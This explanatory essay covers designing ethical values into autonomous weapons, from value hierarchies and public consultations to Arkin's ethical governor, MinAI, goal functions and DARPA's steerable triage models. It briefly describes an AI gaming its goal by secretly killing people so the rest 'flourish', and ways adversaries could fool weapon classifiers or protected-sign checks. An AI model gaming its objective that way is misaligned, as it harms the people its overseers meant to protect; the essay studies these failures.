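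Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, adds that a screen can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm they do. She also shows how much a small omission from a display can matter, using the case of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing everyone aboard. The crew thought the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. Their display left out the rate at which its altitude was changing, so they had to work this out during combat by comparing readings taken at different times.

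Adding that rate to the display is an easy requirement to write. Accountability is harder, because the obvious requirement may weaken it. If an army makes two officers approve every strike so that one can catch the other's mistakes, each may feel less responsible, as people often do when they act in groups. Cummings therefore suggests that designers involve as few people as possible in each decision.

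In a 2023 primer on value sensitive design for autonomous weapons, Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken, a researcher at the University of New South Wales, found no published account of anyone taking an autonomous system through all three investigations to an actual design. Companies and armed forces may have done so without publishing, but secrecy also limits the method, since most citizens can't comment on a classified sensor. Buying procedures are also long and poorly suited to repeated investigations, and the people who did the conceptual work may have changed jobs before the engineers have anything to show them.

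To get around secrecy, she suggests that researchers discuss hypothetical weapons with the public or meet different groups separately. People can then explain what they care about, but they still can't check whether the real weapon follows their advice. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2020) instead studied how 43 public documents from the UN weapons talks treat autonomy and human control. Such documents are easy to obtain, but they mostly contain what governments are willing to tell each other.

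### Values, norms and numbers

Friedman and Kahn's three investigations do not explain how a team turns a value like "safety" into something an engineer can build. The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a values hierarchy for this in 2013, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Delft Design for Values (2018) mentions his example of chicken housing, where the value is animal welfare, a norm might be that hens need enough living space, and a requirement might be the EU's minimum of 750 square centimetres per hen in a cage.

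Slides published by the Dutch professional association KNVI distinguish conceptualisation, which clarifies what a value means in general, from specification, which makes the value definite enough to guide decisions in a particular context. A philosopher can do much of the conceptualisation alone, but specification requires people who know the context, such as how hens behave or how trucks move near a front line.

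Designers can also read the hierarchy from the bottom up. Each requirement should exist for the sake of a norm, and each norm for the sake of a value. If nobody on the team can name the norm behind a requirement, the team has either forgotten to write the norm down or included a requirement it doesn't need. Van de Poel also expects each norm to be an appropriate response to its value, and the norms together to be a sufficient one.

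Verdiesen emphasises that the steps between levels are not logical deductions. For example, animal welfare does not imply 750 square centimetres rather than 900. The hierarchy shows people where someone made a judgement, so that they can dispute it.

Her own example starts from accountability. One norm she derives from it is that the weapon's decision-making should be transparent. Her requirements for this norm include displaying the weapon's decision tree, the civilian harm expected from alternative attacks, and the images it used to tell fighters from civilians. A program made of hand-written rules can display a decision tree, but a deep neural network has no such tree. A team using a neural network would need another requirement for the same norm, such as storing the sensor data from every attack.

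### "Protect civilians", worked through

Suppose the team designing the truck-hunting drone starts with the value of protecting civilians. Its lawyers and soldiers propose three norms:

- Attack only military objects.
- Attack only in places and at times that the commander has checked for civilians.
- Call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

The engineers then write requirements that a tester can check. The numbers here are invented.

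| Limit | Norm it serves | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Attack only military objects | Attacks only three listed models of military truck; wrongly flags at most 1% of civilian trucks | Run the classifier on 5,000 pictures of civilian trucks from the region |
| Area | Attack only where the commander has checked | Cannot arm outside a zone of at most 10 square kilometres | Fly it across the boundary, with and without jamming |
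| Time | Attack only while the check is still valid | Disarms 20 minutes after entering the zone | Let the time run out while it is following a target |
| Abort | Call off an attack on a civilian target | Turns away on command until five seconds before impact; breaks off if the radio link fails | Send the command, or cut the link, at random moments in 200 flights |

The time limit shows how a team might justify one of these numbers. Let *r* be the number of civilian trucks that come into the drone's view each minute, *f* the fraction of them that it wrongly flags, and *T* the length of the search in minutes. The average number of wrong flags per mission is then:

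*r* × *f* × *T*

If one civilian truck appears every two minutes and the drone wrongly flags 1% of them, a 20-minute search produces 0.5 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.1 wrong flags, or about one in every ten missions. A six-hour search produces 1.8 per mission. A team that has settled on the highest average it will accept, *m*, can rearrange the formula to find the longest permissible search:

*T* = *m* / (*r* × *f*)

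Engineers can estimate *f* from test pictures and *r* from traffic counts. But *m* is a judgement about how many mistaken attacks are tolerable, and no treaty gives a figure for it. The estimates may also be wrong when they matter most. If a nearby battle sends families fleeing down the road, *r* might rise tenfold within an hour, and the 20-minute limit would then allow an average of one wrong flag per mission. A team that noticed this might add a requirement that the drone break off when it counts more vehicles than expected. Repeating the investigations is meant to produce corrections like this.

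The three norms do not cover proportionality, so a drone could meet every requirement in the table and still destroy a military truck parked beside a school bus. Proportionality is much harder to turn into a test than a boundary on a map.

### One value, two drones

Two countries could accept the same value and norms and still order different drones. If one were fighting far from home and would accept only one wrong flag in a hundred missions, the formula would limit its drone's search to two minutes, which is almost useless for hunting trucks. That country would therefore drop autonomous attack and require an officer to approve each target.

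The other country is under rocket fire from trucks just across its border. Its planners argue that a truck that gets away will also kill civilians, so they accept one wrong flag in ten missions and keep the 20 minutes. They also want the drone to finish an attack if it loses its radio link in the last few seconds, whereas the first country's drone would turn away.

Critics of the shelled country could say that it is protecting its own civilians at the expense of the drivers across the border. The hierarchy can't settle this dispute, but it shows that the two countries disagree about *m* and about lost links, which are more definite subjects for negotiation than whether civilians matter.

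Value sensitive design also gives no general rule for deciding which value should take priority when values conflict. In 2018 the ethicists Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren argued that designers need an explicit ethical theory alongside it, because otherwise they can't tell genuine moral values from stakeholders' preferences. A design might then satisfy a majority while seriously harming a minority. For weapons, the law provides part of the answer, but designers choosing among lawful designs must still justify giving one value more weight than another.

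### Twelve experts and a rock

Verdiesen and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum tested one way of collecting values in a study published in 2022. They invited 33 autonomous weapons specialists from the armed forces, government, research, industry and a campaign group. Fourteen took part in two online panels, and 12 gave usable answers.

The scenario involved soldiers clearing a road of bombs while an armed autonomous drone protected them. The drone detects movement behind a large rock 300 metres away. Participants considered five things it might do:

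- Recognise weapons aimed at the soldiers and only warn them.
- Recognise the weapons and ask permission to attack.
- Recognise the weapons and attack automatically.
- Identify the three people behind the rock as enemy fighters, with 99% confidence from facial recognition, and attack automatically.
- Identify them in the same way and ask permission to attack.

Participants could also answer that none of these options was acceptable. Before the meeting, each participant listed an advantage and a disadvantage of every option and ranked the options. At the meeting, they chose the values relevant to each option from a list of 16 and noted whether the option promoted or threatened them. They then discussed the values, ranked the options again and compared the results.

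In both rounds the panels ranked the warning first, followed by the two options in which the drone asks permission. The only change was lower in the ranking, where an automatic attack after facial recognition overtook one based on recognising weapons alone. Verdiesen and Dignum take this as a sign that discussing values changes opinions, sometimes unconsciously, since most participants said they had not changed their ranking or had not meant to. But two neighbouring options swapping places among 12 people is weak evidence, and without a comparison group that ranked the options twice with no discussion, nobody can tell whether the discussion caused the swap.

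In the conversation, a computer vision expert considered 99% confidence too uncertain, while military participants without that expertise thought the figure made the drone more reliable. A designer who put "99%" on an operator's screen would need to know that people can interpret it so differently.

Participants also named values missing from the list, including distinction, necessity, precaution, accuracy, security, usability and the mental health of the troops. Distinction and precautions are two of the three main legal duties in an attack. The researchers had compiled the list from earlier studies and a pilot, so even a careful literature search can miss a value that a soldier or lawyer would consider basic. A team that wrote norms directly from that list might have included no requirement for distinction or precautions.

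### A weapon on a budget

When people are asked whether they value safety, control and reliability, they usually say yes to all three. That doesn't help an engineer who can't include everything, so Boshuijzen-van Burken's group gave members of the public a budget to make them choose.

The options came partly from an earlier online session, described in *Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues, 2023). In two hours, 17 anonymous participants, including engineers, lawyers and ethicists, named 51 values, matched some of them to example machines and suggested requirements, such as a log of the machine's decisions and a message to a human before the machine attacks.

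The main study, *Autonomous military systems beyond human control* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues, 2024), asked 1,980 Australians to choose improvements to two machines. The researchers set a price for each improvement with expert advice, and participants could afford at most about a quarter of what was on offer.

The first machine was a minesweeping submarine that detonates a mine on its own once it has identified it with 99% confidence. Participants used sliders to buy more human control, more sonar sensors, more batteries or more parts from Australia and its allies. On human control, 31% left the submarine fully autonomous and 61% required human permission when its confidence was below 99%. Another 6% required permission every time, and 1% wanted hourly monitoring as well. Participants increased human control less often than any other value, but more than two-thirds still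 bought some.

Participants learned that the second machine, a bomb-dropping drone, had hit the intended target in 98% of cases. They could add any of seven features that fitted the budget.

| Feature added to the drone | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40% |
| Emergency communication system | 39% |
| Extra battery power | 32% |
| Human-assisted decision-making | 28% |
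| Geographical restriction | 26% |
| Clasp for spreading seeds | 18% |
| Swarm mode | 10% |

Although 28% bought human assistance, the other 72% didn't necessarily reject it. They may have wanted something else more at that price, and more of them might have bought human assistance if it had cost half as much. The figure also can't show that Australians care less about controlling a bomber than a minesweeper, because the two tasks offered different features in different ways. Participants often wrote that control mattered more when lives were at stake. Of those who left the submarine fully autonomous, 23% chose human assistance for the drone.

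Answers to direct questions about autonomous weapons were simpler. Before the design tasks, 54% supported developing technology that can detect and strike a target autonomously and 33% opposed it. About three-quarters of the opponents said they would object only if the technology was no better than humans at the job.

The comments also showed that participants bought features for reasons the researchers had not expected. The researchers had included video recordings to promote accountability, but many people wanted them to settle disputes about what the drone had hit or to improve the drone. The researchers had treated human control as valuable in itself, while participants mostly wanted it to prevent mistakes. One hoped a person would check that the supposed attack "isn't a party boat or something".

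This difference affects the requirements further down the hierarchy. A camera meant to improve the drone can send low-quality video to the manufacturer, but one meant for accountability needs records that nobody can alter and that an outside investigator can obtain. A designer who looked only at the 40% figure would know that people wanted a camera but not which kind to build.

### Who was missing, and who benefits

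When planning the research, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues listed citizens of hostile nations among the people autonomous weapons affect. None appear in their table of participants, so the people most likely to have the drone flying over them had no say in how it should work. The main survey was for Australian residents, and research ethics rules excluded serving members of the Australian forces.

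Designers may be unable to consult enemy civilians during a war, and the enemy government might punish civilians who answered. But designers could still choose to consult refugees, survivors of earlier air strikes and investigators who have interviewed victims' families. These people might care much more about whether a drone can recognise a wedding convoy than about its battery power.

A careful process can also make a weapon look more acceptable than it is. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues openly list greater public support for military use of these technologies among their aims, alongside improving the systems ethically. The Australian government helped fund the work through a defence research centre. Their university, UNSW, advertises a value-sensitive design method on its page *Shaping technology around the human experience*, in the same list as experience in "positively managing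 the media's coverage of trusted technologies".

None of this makes the survey results wrong, and a weapon that people have helped to improve may be better. But it matters whether the consultation can end with a decision not to build. Verdiesen and Dignum's experts could answer that no option was acceptable. The Australian participants could decline to buy any improvements, but the drone they started with would still drop bombs. A government that cited such a survey as public approval of the weapon would be overstating the results, because participants weren't asked whether to build it.

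### Making human control something engineers can design

If people want human control mainly to prevent mistakes, an approval button may not achieve that. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, set out two conditions for meaningful human control that are stricter than requiring a button in some ways and looser in others.

The American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people control an action, in the sense needed for moral responsibility, if it comes from their own way of making decisions and that way of deciding responds to reasons. On this view, a driver who would brake for a child is in control even on an empty road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea from one person to a whole system of people and machines.

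Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander sends a drone after a truck because it is carrying rockets. The crew then unloads the rockets and 20 refugees climb in. If the drone still attacks because the truck has the right shape, it is no longer tracking the commander's reason for the attack.

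The tracing condition requires that, for anything the system does, at least one person involved in its design or use understands its capabilities and possible effects, and recognises that others may justly hold them responsible. The condition fails if the designers know the software's weaknesses but can't foresee the battle, and the commander in that battle doesn't understand the software.

Engineers can derive requirements from both tracking and tracing. For tracking, testers could stage pairs of scenes that differ in one morally important fact, such as whether a truck carries rockets or people, and require the drone to behave differently in each. They could also change something irrelevant, such as the truck's paint, and require the same behaviour. For tracing, an army could name the responsible officer before each launch, test the officer's knowledge of the drone's known failures and record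 the results. To avoid merely choosing someone to blame, the army would also have to let the officer refuse the launch.

Under these conditions, a person who approves every shot may still lack meaningful control. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. According to Cummings, the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice, their displays were often wrong, and they had too little training. The operators were in the loop, but the system did not track their intention to protect friendly aircraft, and they did not understand it well enough to meet the tracing condition. Conversely, an autonomous weapon could in principle meet both conditions without anyone approving each attack. Campaigners who want a human decision for every death will consider this a serious flaw in the conditions.

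*Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* (Umbrello, 2021) combines this work with value sensitive design, and the two share a weakness. Tracking requires someone to decide whose reasons count and which of them are moral. A designer may want the drone to spare anyone who might be a civilian, while the commander wants every rocket truck destroyed before nightfall. The drone can't fully respond to both. If the team programs in only the commander's reasons, a drone that perfectly carries out a cruel order would seem to be under excellent control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid that result by requiring the reasons to be morally relevant, but the team must then decide which reasons qualify before it can write the test.

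## How could a machine apply a value in combat?

A timer can enforce a 20-minute search limit, but a rule such as "call off an attack on a civilian target" depends on what is happening around the weapon, so software has to apply it during the mission. Researchers have proposed programs that block forbidden attacks, refuse only the most obviously wrong actions, weigh goals against each other, or copy how a chosen person decides. Most of the published evidence comes from simulations and written scenarios.

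### Rules that block an attack

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built a prototype of the ethical governor with colleagues in the late 2000s, partly with US Army funding. He named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. Arkin hoped that robots might behave better than frightened soldiers, because a robot never needs to kill in self-defence and can risk its own destruction to spare civilians. He admitted that nobody could guarantee armies would build robots that way.

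The governor works with prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking hospitals, and obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys in a certain area. If F₁ to Fₙ are the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₘ the obligations, it allows force only when this statement is true:

(not F₁) and … and (not Fₙ) and (O₁ or … or Oₘ)

The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. This is stricter than the law of war, which permits attacks on enemy soldiers but doesn't require them. If the rules don't cover a situation, the robot holds its fire.

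In one of Arkin's simulated missions, a drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a full apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The drone's controller, which the team had set to attack any enemy it identified, proposes an attack. The governor turns the sensor data, map and mission orders into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone". It checks these against the prohibitions and finds that none applies. It then finds an obligation that does apply, because the mission orders require attacks on convoys.

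The governor still has to estimate the harm. It searches for a way to carry out the attack, discarding any option that would damage the hospital. It also discards options that would damage the apartment building, because that much harm exceeds the limit in the team's table for a target of this importance. It allows an attack that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. If it had found no acceptable option, it would have blocked the attack and reported why.

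In another simulation, the drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack. In a similar real case in 2006, American forces watched a Taliban funeral from a drone and did not strike. The rule that blocks the simulated attack shows how a norm can change when it is coded. Its written description forbids attacks on cultural property, but its logical form is broader and forbids attacks on targets near a cultural landmark. The rule also protects the cemetery rather than the mourners, so it would not have stopped the attack if the funeral had been in an open field, even with the fighters' families present.

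The simulations showed that coded rules can restrain a program that would otherwise attack every enemy it found, and that the program can report which rule it applied. They did not show that a machine can establish the facts the rules refer to, because the program was given a correctly identified convoy and a map with a hospital already marked. The team also invented the figures for weapon effects and acceptable damage. Arkin's group openly assumed that accurate identification would become possible.

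In a real attack, a classifier would supply "the target is a military convoy" with a confidence score, so someone would again have to choose a threshold. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a 2024 article, objects that critics of autonomous weapons often treat reliability as one simple measure. The objection is reasonable, but it also counts against the governor's supporters, because a drone might reliably tell trucks from buses and still fail to recognise a wounded soldier. The governor would also fail if its data were wrong, since with the outdated label from Minab in its database, it would have found no prohibition to apply.

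An enemy can also learn the machine's rules and exploit them. In *An Empirical Examination of the Impact of Cross-Cultural Perspectives*, Wyatt and Galliott warn that fighters could hide their weapons or briefly put them down, and that an enemy could trick the machine into attacks that a soldier would have called off because civilians were nearby. They think fixed limits may work for defence at sea or in the air, but not on the ground.

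Arkin's group also designed an "ethical adaptor" to respond to mistakes. After each attack, it compares the actual harm with the harm the robot had predicted. If the actual harm was worse, the adaptor raises a number that the designers call guilt, and the robot loses the use of some or all of its weapons as the number increases. The adaptor can therefore only make the robot more cautious during a mission. It depends on the robot detecting whom it has hurt, which may be difficult from the air.

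Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots* reported that it was unclear when the American defence department would use Arkin's system, if ever.

### A weapon that can only refuse

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), the Australian researchers Galliott and Scholz propose a much simpler system called MinAI, for "minimally-just" AI. People choose the target in the usual way, and the weapon never picks one itself. As it approaches, the weapon looks for protected signs such as the red cross, protected sites, and people who are surrendering or out of the fight. If it finds any of these that the planners did not expect, it abandons the attack.

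Galliott and Scholz argue that Arkin's governor has to interpret too much. Because it reasons about proportionality and rules of engagement, it has more opportunities to make a fatal mistake, especially when interests conflict, than MinAI, which only checks for reasons to stop. They consider MinAI a moral duty because it would make today's weapons safer, whatever people decide about autonomous ones. Refusing to strike can still cause harm, because a diverted missile has to come down somewhere and a rocket launcher left intact may fire later.

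The MinAI proposal mentions a missile hitting a Red Cross facility and a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses. A weapon that recognised a short list of protected signs might have avoided the Red Cross facility. It would still have hit the train, because passenger trains carry no protected sign. To avoid that, the weapon would also have to recognise trains and tell which ones carry civilians. Each such addition makes MinAI more like the complicated system it was supposed to replace.

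One worry is that an enemy will paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that the law already forbids such deception, that an army could check a suspicious site with the Red Cross, and that the sign is distinctive enough that an enemy who misuses it may attract attention. Most importantly, the weapon reacts only to signs that planners did not expect. If planners establish that a red cross is false, they can program the weapon to treat it as expected and attack anyway. The weapon also keeps a log for later review.

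This works well against repeated misuse, though the trick may still succeed the first time. It also lets the planners override the safeguard. If they mistake a real hospital for a disguised ammunition store, the weapon will ignore the red cross on its roof.

An enemy might also try to fool the image recognition. In one experiment that Galliott and Scholz describe, researchers marked stop signs to look worn, and a classifier classified every one as a 45-mph speed limit sign. A second team used a detector, which first has to find the sign in a wider scene, and it recognised the stop signs every time. Galliott and Scholz find it hard to imagine a trick that works from every distance and angle and in any light, but they call for more research.

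They also want the code and training images to be public, so that outsiders can look for weaknesses and poorer countries can use the system cheaply. They expect openness to make the system stronger over time, as it often does with security software. But an enemy could study the same files, and an army can't update a missile it has already fired.

Galliott and Scholz describe a concept and report no test of it. Galliott was more cautious three years later, when he and Wyatt wrote that a system that recognises the red cross accurately in a laboratory may fail to do so in battle. Even if MinAI never failed, it would do little for most civilians, such as a farm worker in a pickup, because they don't display a protective symbol.

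### Weighing goals against each other

Nobody can write a rule for every situation, and two rules may conflict. Elands, Huizing and colleagues, researchers at the Dutch research organisation TNO, therefore propose giving military machines a goal function, which scores each possible action by how well it serves several goals at once. In its simplest form:

score = *w*₁ × *g*₁ + *w*₂ × *g*₂ + …

Each *g* measures how well the action would serve one goal, and each *w* is the weight of that goal. The machine predicts the results of each possible action, calculates the action's score and chooses the action with the highest score.

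Suppose the truck-hunting drone finds a rocket truck in a village. It can attack at once, wait until the truck reaches the open road, or leave it alone. Attacking at once rates 0.9 for stopping the truck and 0.4 for civilian safety. Waiting rates 0.6 and 0.9, because the truck may escape but fewer people live along the road. Leaving the truck alone rates 0 and 1, which for simplicity ignores the people its rockets might kill. The weights for stopping the truck and for civilian safety add up to 1.

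| Weight on civilian safety | Attack now | Wait | Leave it alone | Drone's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.30 | Attack now |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.90 | Leave it alone |

The drone switches from attacking to waiting when the weight on civilian safety passes 0.375. A government might easily defend giving civilians "substantial weight" but find it much harder to explain why it chose 0.37 rather than 0.38, even though the village's safety could depend on that difference.

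Elands and colleagues want to divide responsibility for the machine as a constitution divides power. The legislature sets the ethical and legal goals, including the laws of war. The government and military authorities add the strategic goals and rules of engagement for a mission, and the commander turns these into a mission goal function. Manufacturers test whether the machine follows the function, and courts decide who is to blame if something goes wrong. The machine may never change the function. The public could inspect the ethical part, which would take these choices away from programmers and tired officers.

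Under the plan, the machine explains the action it has chosen to the commander, who can approve or veto it. But anyone who overrides a plan based on the goal function must answer for disregarding limits set by the legislature or military authorities, and may have to justify the decision in court. That could discourage commanders from using the veto when it matters most. An officer who sees children near the truck might hesitate to overrule a score that parliament has approved.

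### Adding up a society's values

A legislature would still have to get its weights from somewhere. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, suggest a kind of vote. Their proposal is for AI in general, but Kester also worked on the military plan. People first agree on a list of measurable factors that may count. Each person then divides one vote among the factors, and the formula adds everyone's scores together:

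U(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = Σₙ Σᵢ *w*ᵢⁿ × *f*ᵢⁿ(*C*ᵢ)

Here *n* stands for a person and *i* for a factor. *C*ᵢ is the measured value of the factor, and *w*ᵢⁿ is the share of the vote that person *n* gives it. The function *f*ᵢⁿ describes how the person's concern grows with that value, such as whether a tenth death matters as much as the first. *s*, *a* and *s*′ stand for the situation before, the action, and the situation after. Aliman and Kester include all three because people judge who did something, how they did it, and what resulted. The same number of deaths may seem much worse after a deliberate attack than after an accident.

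In the truck example, suppose 60% of citizens give foreign civilians' safety a weight of 0.2 and 40% give it 0.7. The average is 0.4, so the drone waits. If 10% of citizens switched from 0.7 to 0.2, the average would fall to 0.35 and the drone would attack the village. The villagers have no vote, but Aliman and Kester allow a society to impose legal rules as fixed limits on the function, which could protect them from the worst results of such a vote.

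A goal function can also fail when the machine achieves the stated goal in a way nobody wanted. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, give the example of a machine told to make all people flourish, which secretly kills people until the few who remain are flourishing. Similarly, a drone scored on preventing rocket attacks might destroy every truck in the district. Aliman and Kester blame such failures partly on functions that measure only the outcome and ignore how people feel about the plan now. They suggest that before a function is approved, people should experience simulated events, perhaps in virtual reality, and have their reactions measured. This might expose a terrible plan, but nobody can preview every situation a drone will meet.

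They also want society to update the function at regular intervals, as it holds elections. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for the armed forces, with separate review cycles for regulation, design, development and operation. Its example is a set of automatic guns that guard the gate of a military base against suicide car bombers but also put bystanders at risk. Reports from the gate might lead the army to retrain the guards, redesign the guns or reconsider its ethical guidelines. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, also describes alignment as a process that continues after a system is in use. In war, though, the evidence for each revision may include deaths that occurred under the previous version.

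By 2024 the Dutch group treated the goal function as one method among many, and its example of a goal function was for a car. Gros, Kester and colleagues then developed a numerical model of society's moral preferences about how automated vehicles behave, in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025). Elands and colleagues had acknowledged that their own claims still needed validation for military use.

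### Four nations in one score

One recent model shows what can go wrong when designers turn national values into numbers. *A Combat Scenario-Based Model for Quantifying Ethical Decision-Making in Military AI* (2025), a conference paper reprinted in *In Compliance Magazine*, scores the decisions of an AI fighter pilot. One part of the score represents the values of the United States, the European Union, South Korea and China. According to the study, China has not disclosed its ethical principles for military AI, so the model uses state security, social stability and central control, which come from China's civilian guidelines. Another part represents the law of war, including distinction and proportionality. The model adjusts both parts for the tactical situation, such as how little time the pilot has. A further weight sets how much national values count relative to the law.

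The study ran the model on 38 scenarios with many combinations of weights and randomly generated battlefield conditions, then sorted the scenarios by how much the scores varied. It classes six as stable and suitable for autonomous decisions with little human involvement, including a limited airstrike in an area where civilians live.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the results. A stable score means the formula gives similar answers when the inputs change, but those answers could all be wrong. The inputs were also synthetic, so they contain no information about real civilians. The published grouping leaves out four of the 38 scenarios, including the one in which the AI must recognise an enemy's gesture of surrender. It also classes the escort of a threatened civilian aircraft as stable, although elsewhere the study lists it among the scenarios whose legal scores varied most.

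Weighing national values against the law is a more basic mistake. A state may not break the law of war because an attack scores well on its national values. Yet the study finds that scores varied least when the two counted about equally, and presents this as the best balance. Treating the law as a fixed limit, as Aliman and Kester allow, avoids this problem.

### Copying a chosen person's values

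DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme called In the Moment in 2022 for decisions on which trusted experts disagree. Its test case is battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first when they can't treat everyone. The programme tries to measure how a particular person decides and build software that decides in a similar way, rather than look for one correct set of values. DARPA planned to start with small units and move on to mass-casualty events. It also planned to show medical professionals decisions made by people and by programs, without revealing which were which, and ask which decision-maker they would hand the job to.

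Brian Hu and colleagues published an early test from the programme in 2024, *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. They wrote or collected 62 triage scenarios, each with several possible answers, and labelled the answers according to six attributes of a decision-maker:

- Following medical protocol.
- Treating patients equally.
- Avoiding risk.
- Staying with the current patient.
- Favouring patients who seem to deserve help more.
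- Doing the most good overall.

Suppose two soldiers are bleeding badly after an explosion that one of them caused by ignoring orders. A medic who scores high on the fifth attribute would treat the other soldier first, while one who scores low would ignore blame. Hu and colleagues described an attribute to a large language model and told the model to decide like someone who scored high or low on it. They measured alignment by how often the model chose the answer with the matching label.

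The researchers found they could steer the models' choices with instructions, without retraining. Scores improved when they asked a model the same question several times and combined the answers. They also asked it to decide as the opposite kind of person would, and counted each of those answers as a vote against that choice. The models dated from 2023 and were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the exact scores now matter less than the method.

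Adams and colleagues, in *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), use numbers instead of "high" and "low". Their program uses a few worked examples to rate each possible answer on each attribute, then picks the answer closest to a target profile. If the target for favouring deserving patients is 0.2, an answer rated 0.1 beats one rated 0.9. The program did better than several other methods on sets of questions about everyday morality and helpful answers. An observer can compare the ratings with the target, which is easier than guessing why a model chose a patient.

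A high alignment score shows only that the program matched the labels or the person, and the person may be wrong. The Geneva Conventions allow medics to prioritize the wounded only for urgent medical reasons, so a medic breaks the law by treating a soldier last for causing the explosion, or by treating lightly wounded comrades before dying enemies. A program that copied either medic perfectly would make the same unlawful choices. The programme's approach therefore needs legal limits on which profiles anyone may choose.

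Six numbers also leave out much of what makes someone a good medic, such as noticing that a quiet patient has stopped breathing. And instructions may not fully override the values a language model learned in ordinary training.

The results are even less informative about targeting, because the medic wants to save everyone in a triage scenario and can often examine a patient again. An army that wanted to copy a respected officer's targeting decisions would also have to find out which were mistakes, and the victims of those mistakes may never have been counted.

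### Software that advises the commander

A machine could also apply values without controlling a weapon. In *An Ethically Assisted Future*, Robinson, a US Navy commander at the Naval War College, imagines an "Ethical Assistant" that compares a proposed strategy with the nation's stated values. It would warn leaders about mismatches before an operation, estimate how allies and enemies would see the plan, and keep checking as events unfolded. People would still make the decisions. Robinson forecasts such software but did not build it.

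The paper opens with an invented disaster in 2031. While the admirals are watching a Chinese fleet a thousand miles away, about 60 fishing boats approach an American destroyer at night off Vietnam with their floodlights on. A faulty encryption update cuts the ship's contact with its drones. The captain assumes that China is attacking and switches on the automated defences, which sink 37 boats and kill 753 people.

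An Ethical Assistant might have warned the admirals that sending a lone destroyer with automated guns into crowded fishing waters conflicted with their aim of protecting friendly nations. It is less clear that the assistant could have helped the captain, who had minutes to decide and was wrong about the facts, not about the value of fishermen's lives. A program given the same faulty data might also have reported that the ship was under attack.

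Robinson expects one of the main benefits to come from building the assistant, because a nation would have to discover which values it really puts first. That could be useful, but governments often keep their priorities vague on purpose, to hold a coalition together or to avoid admitting what they would sacrifice. Commanders may also treat the absence of a warning as permission. Cummings worries that screens distance people from the harm they do, and that concern would apply even more strongly to software that labels an officer's attack as consistent with the nation's values.

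### Who sets the values, and who can check them

A government choosing between the four ways of controlling a machine would also be choosing who gets to decide its values.

| Approach | Who sets the values | What an outsider could inspect | How a nation could change them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | Lawyers, officers and engineers who write the rules | Each rule, in code and in plain language | Edit the rules; Arkin's design requires two-key permission for those based on the law of war |
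| Minimal rule set | Existing law; planners decide which signs to expect | Code and training images, if published as proposed | Add protected signs or sites, retrain the software and repeat the legal review |
| Goal function | Legislature, government and commander | Published ethical weights | Adopt new weights |
| Steered decision-maker | Whoever picks the person or profile to copy | The target profile and the program's ratings | Pick another profile, without retraining |

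An outsider couldn't predict every attack from the published values alone. A citizen might learn that the drone gives civilian safety a weight of 0.5, but not that its sensors registered a crowded village as nearly empty. Armies also usually keep their rules of engagement secret, so the public would see at most part of the governor's rules or the mission goals. An independent inspector with security clearance could check more and test whether the machine's behavior matches the published values.

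A government might correct a bias in an afternoon with a new profile, but an angry minister or an intruder could use one to remove a protection just as quickly. Arkin's two-key rule slows down both kinds of change. It makes most sense for protections that no government should be free to drop, while a country may reasonably want to adjust its mission goals more often.

Elands and colleagues suggest combining a goal function with hard-coded rules. The machine would discard every action that breaks a rule and use the weights only to choose among the rest. They accept that it may miss the action with the highest score, but expect people to understand and trust the machine more. A country that built its drones this way could change the weights after an election and keep the rule against attacking people who surrender. However, the rule would protect only those whose surrender the drone could recognise.

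## Why are the values of war hard to specify for a machine?

Before a drone can follow a rule against attacking people who surrender, an engineer has to decide what surrender looks like on camera, how long the drone must watch for it, and what it should do about an armed man standing next to someone surrendering. Most of the values that armies profess raise similar questions. Proportionality is harder to specify because it requires comparing civilian deaths with military gains, and nobody has found a common unit for them.

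### Surrender

The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Critics of autonomous weapons say that a machine cannot apply this rule because it cannot read intentions. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article that defends such weapons, replies that the machine doesn't need to. The person surrendering has to make the intention clear, and soldiers know the accepted signs, such as dropping their weapons and raising their hands, or showing a white flag. Software can learn to recognise these signs, and the article says some existing weapons already do.

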